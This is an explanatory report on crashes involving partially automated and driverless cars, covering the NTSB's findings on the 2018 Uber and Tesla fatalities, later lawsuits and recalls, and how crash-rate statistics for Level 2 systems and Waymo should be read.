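In March 2018 two people died in crashes involving cars that were steering and controlling their own speed while someone in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March. Five days later a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Both cars recorded what their software did, and Uber's car also filmed the person in the driver's seat, so investigators could reconstruct the last seconds before each crash in detail.

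The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated both crashes. It determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it does not assign legal fault and cannot enforce its recommendations.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). It was about 10 p.m., and the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It could do all the driving on routes Uber had mapped, but an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

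The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of that period.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Where it expected her to go | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Looking down |
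| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
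| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Turning the wheel |

The car's radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, and its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her less than half a second later. The system tracked her until the impact.

The analysis went wrong. The software predicted where an object would go by combining the object's past positions with a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving along a lane. It did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

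Uber had not included "crossing the road" among the software's possible goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification, but it never did. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had reported meeting jaywalkers, and the operators' training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

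### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right, around the object. Three tenths of a second later, steering around it was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented the crash. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

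After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably made less difference than it seems, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to the low or middle 30s mph within that limit, and to the low 20s under the looser limit that Uber adopted later. The car lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds before the delay, when the software had detected Herzberg but did not predict that she would cross. Uber later simulated the crash with newer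 software, which classified her as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, often because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

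Volvo assumed perfect sensors in these simulations, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of its approach. However, Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Herzberg might have survived if the same distracted person had been driving an ordinary Volvo.

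### The operator and her employer

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events, but its records showed no such activity.

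The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Complacency may explain why she thought it was safe to watch a show, since she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. But the show was already playing when she reached the public road, and her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash. Her attention therefore did not simply fade during long, uneventful monitoring, as it does in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, so we cannot tell from the recordings how much of her behaviour the automation caused.

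The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television unnoticed.

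The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Her blood tested positive for methamphetamine at a level that strongly suggested impairment.

### Where Tempe belongs on the SAE scale

The NTSB said Uber's system was intended to be Level 4, and J3016 classifies prototypes by intent. But the operator had to watch the road constantly, like a Level 2 driver. The prototype did not meet the requirements for Level 3 because it relied on her in emergencies.

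Herzberg's death would count as a Level 4 crash if crashes were classified by design intent, but would be grouped with Level 2 crashes if the person's role were used instead. Classifying by role is more useful for judging the middle levels, because the crash happened when a person failed to supervise, and a finished Level 4 car has no supervisor.

Still, Tempe is an odd example of Level 2, and the crash should not be treated as typical of either level. The operator was a paid employee with three weeks of training, which should have made her better at supervising than most car owners. But her car ran unfinished software and lacked the emergency braking that any owner of the same Volvo would have had.

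### The last ten seconds in Mountain View

The Tesla in Mountain View was a finished product, a Model X. Its driver was on his way to work, heading south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, switched on. The Almanac identified him as Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple.

The highway divides there, with an exit lane on the far left. Between the exit lane and Huang's lane was a gore, a long triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, which widened from a point until it reached a concrete barrier. Ten seconds before the crash, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph, with its cruise control set to 75. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the rest of the sequence.

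| Seconds before impact | Distance to the barrier | What Autopilot did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 171 m | Steered left towards the gore | Applied no detectable force to the wheel |
| 3.9 | 114 m | No longer detected a car ahead, and began to accelerate from 62 mph | The same |
| 0 | 0 m | Hit the barrier at 71 mph | Had neither braked nor steered |

Autopilot relied on its cameras to find the lane. The line on the left of the gore was clear, but the line on the right, which marked the edge of Huang's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost track of the lane, had followed the stronger line on the left, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera, though investigators who drove the route a few days later could see the lines without difficulty. The NTSB could not determine exactly why the software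 followed the wrong path.

Once the Tesla was in the gore, Autopilot treated the area as a lane. The car ahead had stayed on the highway, so the space in front of the Tesla appeared free. Autopilot therefore sped up towards the speed Huang had set, which would have been reasonable in a real lane.

The collision warning and automatic braking did not respond either. Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not highway barriers. Federal tests of such systems used only vehicles as targets and were run at no more than 45 mph. Uber's software had detected Herzberg but predicted her path incorrectly, whereas the Tesla never identified the barrier as an obstacle.

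### The hands-on-wheel check and the phone

Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another car, it gave a warning only after three minutes without detecting such a force. At 65 mph a car covers more than five kilometres in that time. The first warning was visual, followed by a sound 15 seconds later and another after 10 more seconds. If the driver did not respond within five seconds, the car slowed to a stop in its lane.

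Huang received two visual warnings and one audible warning in the last 19 minutes of the trip, but none in the final 15 minutes. Autopilot detected no force on the wheel for 43% of the last minute. A light touch does not always register, so he might have been resting his hands on the wheel for some of that time. The check could not detect whether he was looking at the road.

He was probably looking at his phone. A strategy game was open on it when he crashed, and in the previous 11.5 minutes it had used about 200 kilobytes of data a minute, which is typical of online play. Records show the game was also active during his commutes earlier that week. The NTSB could not establish that he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. But the barrier was in plain view, with two traffic cones and a fallen barricade in front of it, and he did not react for nearly six seconds.

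Huang also knew about the problem. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered towards the gore several times before. Four days before the crash, he wrote to the friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again that morning. The car's data contained two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. In both, he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

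Experiencing a fault can make drivers trust a system less, but it did not prevent this crash. Huang may have learned that he could catch the mistake when it happened, which was true as long as he was watching. His earlier corrections suggest that he could supervise Autopilot at this spot, so he was most likely paying less attention on 23 March.

The barrier should have had a working crash cushion, a device that collapses to slow a car gradually. Eleven days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius had hit the cushion at more than 75 mph and crushed it, and the Prius driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage, and the state's transport department had not replaced the cushion by the time Huang crashed. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. Vehicles had damaged it at least 12 times since 2006, so people driving by hand made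 mistakes there too.

### What the NTSB recommended and who acted

The NTSB gave two probable causes for the Mountain View crash. Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and Huang failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed the car's poor monitoring of his attention as a contributing factor. For the Tempe crash, it had named only the operator's inattention as the probable cause and put Uber's failings among the contributing factors. The difference is hard to justify from the sequence of events alone, since Uber's software also made a serious mistake that a person failed to correct. The NTSB may have expected more from a product on sale than from a prototype that everyone knew would fail sometimes.

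The NTSB made two of its main recommendations for Level 2 cars in 2017, after a crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing the highway. It asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and to monitor drivers' attention more effectively. The table lists these recommendations and the main ones from the two 2018 crashes, with the response at the time of each report unless a later date is given.

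| Recommendation | Addressed to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Finish setting up a system for managing safety risks | Uber | In progress in 2019 |
| Review developers' safety plans before allowing tests | Arizona | No such process by late 2019 |
| Make developers' safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them | NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator | Still voluntary in 2019 |
| Limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions | Six carmakers | Five described steps they were taking; Tesla sent no formal response |
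| Monitor drivers' attention more effectively | Six carmakers | Tesla alone sent no formal response, but it shortened its alert times |
| Set performance standards for driver monitoring, then require them | NHTSA, with SAE International helping to write them | No standards when the NTSB later summarised its work |
| Repair crash cushions promptly | California | Contractors on call to make repairs within 48 hours |

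Uber made the most extensive changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car again had two people on board. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor. Uber also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. It restricted its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its safety management system, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving group to another developer, Aurora.

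Tesla disagreed with the recommendation to limit where Autopilot could be used. It told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is safe to use it. But under J3016, Level 2 features have a limited design domain, and Tesla's own manual said that Autosteer was meant for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver, as had happened in Williston. The road had more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. The NTSB thought this crash might not have happened if NHTSA had made sure that carmakers imposed such limits.

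Restricting Autopilot to certain types of road would probably not have saved Huang, though, because he was on a divided highway without cross traffic, the kind of road Autopilot was designed for. The manual also warned against using Autopilot where lane markings were faded. To enforce that limit, the car would have had to recognise faded markings itself, and misreading the markings was part of what went wrong.

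Better monitoring might have helped Huang more. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning to 10 seconds at 90 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph. The NTSB still considered this too slow, because most crashes develop within a few seconds, and Huang's car had left its lane less than six seconds before impact. A later update gave an immediate warning if the driver's hands were off the wheel and the software detected unusual lane lines. That comes closer to addressing the problem in Mountain View, but nobody knows whether it would have worked there. A driver-facing camera could have detected, well before the car reached the gore, that Huang was looking down.

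The commentary *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* also drew on the Mountain View findings, and urged regulators to set minimum requirements for how these cars communicate with their drivers. NHTSA preferred to act when it found a defect, which the NTSB called misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot was defective, and NHTSA later opened a full investigation.

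The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed one recommendation on limiting where these systems work in September 2024. Carmakers may not have adopted it, because the NTSB also closes recommendations that no longer apply. The summary also notes that partial automation and driver monitoring still had no performance standards.

### Responsibility in court

The NTSB's findings on probable cause have no direct legal effect, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The courts therefore had to decide separately who was responsible.

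Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber received no criminal penalty, although the NTSB had found that it removed the second operator, rarely checked its videos and switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

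Huang's family sued Tesla, which settled in April 2024 just before the trial, so no jury decided how to divide the responsibility. A federal jury in Miami did divide it in another case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, was looking for his dropped phone when his Tesla ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

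On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Later that month Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

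The jury held the manufacturer partly responsible even though the driver had a duty to supervise. The percentages it assigned apply only to that crash, but they show that a company can classify a feature as Level 2, tell drivers to pay attention and still be liable when they do not.

### Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB has since investigated crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 feature that allows hands-free driving on approved highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two fatal crashes from early 2024. On 24 February, in San Antonio, Texas, a car in partial automation mode hit the back of a stopped SUV. On 3 March, another hit a stopped vehicle in Philadelphia.

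In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB examined drunk driving as well as the automation. It found limitations in driver monitoring, deficiencies in Ford's implementation of the system, and a lack of guidelines for carmakers introducing such features. It also noted that federal rules do not require cars to record data about partial automation, and that manufacturers knew too little about crashes involving their own systems.

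BlueCruise already had the kind of camera that might have detected Huang looking at his phone. But a camera that checks only where a driver is looking could miss a driver who is facing the road but too drunk to respond.

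## Crash rates at different levels

Investigations like those in Tempe and Mountain View can show how supervision fails, but determining whether supervised automation crashes more often than ordinary driving requires comparing crashes per mile at each level. A fair comparison would cover the same kinds of roads, drivers and cars, and count the same kinds of crashes. No published figures meet all of these conditions.

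Differences in road type alone can reverse a comparison of crash rates. In the invented example below, drivers using a Level 2 system crash more often than people driving by hand, by 20% on motorways and 10% in cities. The rates are crashes per million miles.

| | Motorway rate | City rate | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.5 | 3.0 | 30% | 2.25 |
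| Level 2 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.87 |

The overall crash rate for manual driving is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.25, and for Level 2 it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.87. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 61% fewer crashes per mile, even though its system has a higher crash rate than manual driving on both kinds of road. If the system were used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 2.49, 11% higher than the manual rate.

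In 2021, interstate highways carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate on other roads was about three times as high. Drivers can also distort crash-rate comparisons on a single road if they switch the system off when traffic or weather gets difficult.

### What carmakers have to report

The largest collection of reports on crashes involving automation comes from a 2021 NHTSA order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window allows for handovers just before the crash and for confusion about who was driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current requirements, which took effect on 16 June 2025.

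| Deadline | Level 2 | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
| Middle of the next month | Nothing further | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the hitting |

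NHTSA expects about 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and about 5,425 for automated driving systems. It said the Level 2 estimate matched the number it had been receiving. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes since July 2021 in which an automated driving system was engaged. Espeland (2026), who presented the same crashes for NHTSA, said they occurred in the four years up to June 2025 and that the presentation made no safety claims.

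Almost half of the expected reports on automated driving concern crashes too minor for the five-day deadline, and a Level 2 manufacturer would not have to report most of those at all. The two annual estimates are therefore a poor basis for concluding that automated driving is more dangerous than Level 2, even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems.

Manufacturers also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems usually record a crash in detail, whereas many Level 2 cars record little and cannot send it to the manufacturer. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. A company with better data connections can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just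 as often. This matters for figures such as the 207 Level 2 crashes that Tesla reported for May 2026, its highest monthly total according to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*.

The same model of car can also appear in both sets of data. Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, had eight reported crashes by late November 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Four were in the data for automated driving and happened in Austin at 5 mph or less. The other four, including one at 53 mph, were in the Level 2 data because test drivers were supervising prototypes with steering wheels. The faster crash reflects where Tesla tests the car as much as its level of automation at the time.

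Above all, the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But Waymo was also putting many more cars on the road. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported for 2026 by early October, the Waymo was standing still.

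When NHTSA sought comments on the order in 2026, some commenters asked it to collect mileage. NHTSA refused because it uses the order as an early warning of possible defects and did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. It can still request a car's mileage or SAE level when it investigates a particular problem. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it leaves the country without a crash rate for any level.

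### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's longest investigation of a Level 2 system, EA22-002, grew out of an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot that began in August 2021. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside about half of them. The agency sorted the other 467 into three groups, according to InsideEVs.

| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 |
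| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface, such as a wet one | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The first group resembles the track experiment in which drivers watched an obstacle and hit it. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported that in 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. The crashes after an accidental switch-off could not happen in manual driving, because they occur when a driver does not realise that the car has stopped steering. The 145 crashes on slippery surfaces are weaker evidence about supervision, because cars without automation also slide off wet roads.

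NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and considered Autopilot's warnings and controls too weak for a system that needs constant supervision.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had made with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded in its filing that the controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. The remedy was a software update. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, it included extra checks when drivers switched on the steering feature or used it away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the update by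 January 2026.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to evaluate whether the recall update had worked, because it was concerned about crashes of updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. By May, Tesla had reported 20 crashes since releasing the update, according to the Associated Press (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quoted a letter in which NHTSA said it could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update if the cabin camera was covered.

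Drivers also had to switch on one part of the remedy themselves, a stronger slowdown to alert them that Autopilot had disengaged. Fortune (2024) quoted Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, as saying he struggled to believe that much analysis had gone into proving the changes would improve safety. The 20 crashes don't show whether the update improved safety, because nobody published an estimate of how many would have happened without it.

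NHTSA has since investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving as well, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported that the agency was escalating its investigation after a series of crashes. One concern is the software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA noted that Tesla began work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Even a company whose cars transmit a lot of data can therefore report a crash long after it happens.

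The Autopilot investigation is good evidence that drivers using a Level 2 system have crashes that attentive drivers could avoid. But NHTSA selected crashes in which the system had been on, so the investigation cannot show how many crashes the same drivers would have had without it, or how many the system prevented.

### Separating partial automation from automatic braking

Cars with Level 2 systems usually also have automatic emergency braking and other features that intervene only in an emergency. A simple comparison with cars that have neither would credit the Level 2 system with preventing crashes that the emergency braking prevented. Two related American organisations funded by insurers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have tried to separate the effects of Level 2, which they call "partial automation", from those of the emergency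 features.

HLDI uses claims data from insurers that cover 85% of the private passenger vehicles in the United States. In an early bulletin, it wrote that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, appeared to be preventing crashes, but that more research was needed to understand how. HLDI's 2021 studies of Nissan and BMW cars did not support that early impression.

IIHS (2024) summarised those studies. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with warnings and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, made no significant difference.

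The increase from 13% to 25% may come from better automatic braking rather than from Level 1 automation. BMWs without adaptive cruise control used only radar for automatic braking, while those with it also used a camera and could brake automatically over a wider range of speeds.

Insurance claims also include many low-speed bumps in places where few people would use a Level 2 system, and these could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied the same models using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She examined motorways and similar limited-access roads separately from roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She adjusted for the driver's age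 and sex, the state, and the car's model and year.

The table compares cars that had the automation with cars that had only the corresponding emergency feature. A ratio of 0.74 means a 26% lower crash rate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Car and type of crash | System added | Ratio on limited-access roads | Ratio on roads up to 35 mph |
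|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | Level 2 | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, drifting out of the lane | Level 2 | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, drifting out of the lane | Level 2 | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) | 0.90 (0.69–1.18) | |

Something about the cars or their owners, other than the Nissan system, probably caused the reduction in crashes. The reduction was at least as large on slow local roads as on motorways, although drivers rarely use the system on local roads and its steering works there only behind another vehicle. Better headlights are one possible cause, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive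 differently.

The check on slow roads is also weak because Cicchino knew how far each group of cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist did a larger share of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on local roads because they spent less time there. Their true motorway crash rate would then be lower than the calculation suggests, and the system might have helped prevent crashes after all.

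Automatic braking, by contrast, had a clear benefit. On limited-access roads, Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues without them. Studies of other makes had found similar reductions. HLDI (2025) noted that earlier studies had consistently linked many of Mazda's driver assistance features to lower insurance losses.

### What the insurance studies could have missed

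IIHS and HLDI compared cars that had a Level 2 system with cars that did not, but could not tell whether the system was on during a crash. Most drivers use these systems only occasionally. In a trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, and individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65%. Owners of 28% of the General Motors cars with Super Cruise never used it.

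If drivers use a system only occasionally, even a large effect on crash risk changes their overall crash rate only slightly. Suppose drivers use a system for 10% of their motorway miles and are twice as likely to crash during those miles. Their overall motorway crash rate would rise by only 10%, for a ratio of 1.10. The confidence interval for the BMW system runs up to 1.17, so at that level of use the study could not rule out that the system doubled the risk while it was on. It also could not rule out that the system halved the risk, which would give a ratio of 0.95.

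Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and reported no meaningful difference in crash risk. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) recorded when drivers used the system and found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than with manual driving or adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. However, hard braking is an imperfect measure of crash risk, because a driver who fails to notice a hazard does not brake hard either.

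The cars in the Nissan and BMW studies also had early systems, and newer ones may be better or worse. But even a very good motorway system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were unintentional lane departures or rear-end crashes on interstate highways. If drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and automatic braking already prevents some of those.

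### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for its systems that look far better than anything IIHS found. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis by a critic of the company, reports that Tesla says Full Self-Driving has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

Road type could explain part of this. The engineer Noah Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for the amount of freeway driving and concluded that crash rates with Autopilot on and with only the car's active safety systems on were closer than Tesla had reported.

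But road type probably cannot explain a ninefold difference by itself. Tesla's October 2026 report put 42% of Full Self-Driving miles off the highway. At the invented manual rates above, a driver with that mix would have 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 3.0 = 1.55 crashes per million miles. The average manual driver's rate of 2.25 is only about 1.5 times as high. Differences between the cars also affect the comparison, since automatic braking alone roughly halved one type of crash in the Nissan study. The definition of a major collision affects it too, and drivers may switch the system off before a difficult stretch of road.

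Tesla's crash figures are also lower because drivers prevented some crashes by taking over. Including the driver's contribution is fair for a Level 2 system, which manufacturers sell as a combination of person and machine. But the figures cannot show that the software would be safe without a driver, and the safety of the combination may change as drivers become less attentive.

Motorhead drew the opposite conclusion from the federal reports. Tesla's Level 2 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 rose by 186% from a year earlier on non-highway roads, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. Motorhead argued that crashes had grown faster than mileage, which would mean that the crash rate rose. The shift towards city driving could not fully explain such a rise, because highway crashes also increased sharply. However, the federal Level 2 data include Autopilot as well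 as Full Self-Driving, so dividing all these crashes by the miles for Full Self-Driving would overstate its rate. Even a rising rate would not support the title's claim that the system is "less safe than humans" without a comparison with people driving similar cars on similar roads.

### Waymo and human drivers

Level 4 has much better data, but only for one company. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without anyone in the driver's seat, while other operators publish little or nothing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, uses this mileage to compare Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles. Neither figure includes freeway miles, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time.

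The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even slight contact, while people report only about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicate reports, crashes off public roads, incidents that were not really crashes, and crashes in which the automation was not driving. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which raised Waymo's crash rate.

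This judgment greatly affects Waymo's crash rate. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes left after the first step, only 64 passed the test. Counting all 372 would have given Waymo a rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06, but counting only the 64 gave it a rate of 1.28. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the other 308 crashes. An error that large seems unlikely, especially since police were involved in only 16% of all the rejected automated-car crashes.

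| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind by another car | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
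| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The difference was smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%) or Los Angeles (71%). In Austin the rates were about the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The result for cyclists is also too uncertain to show whether Waymo was better or worse.

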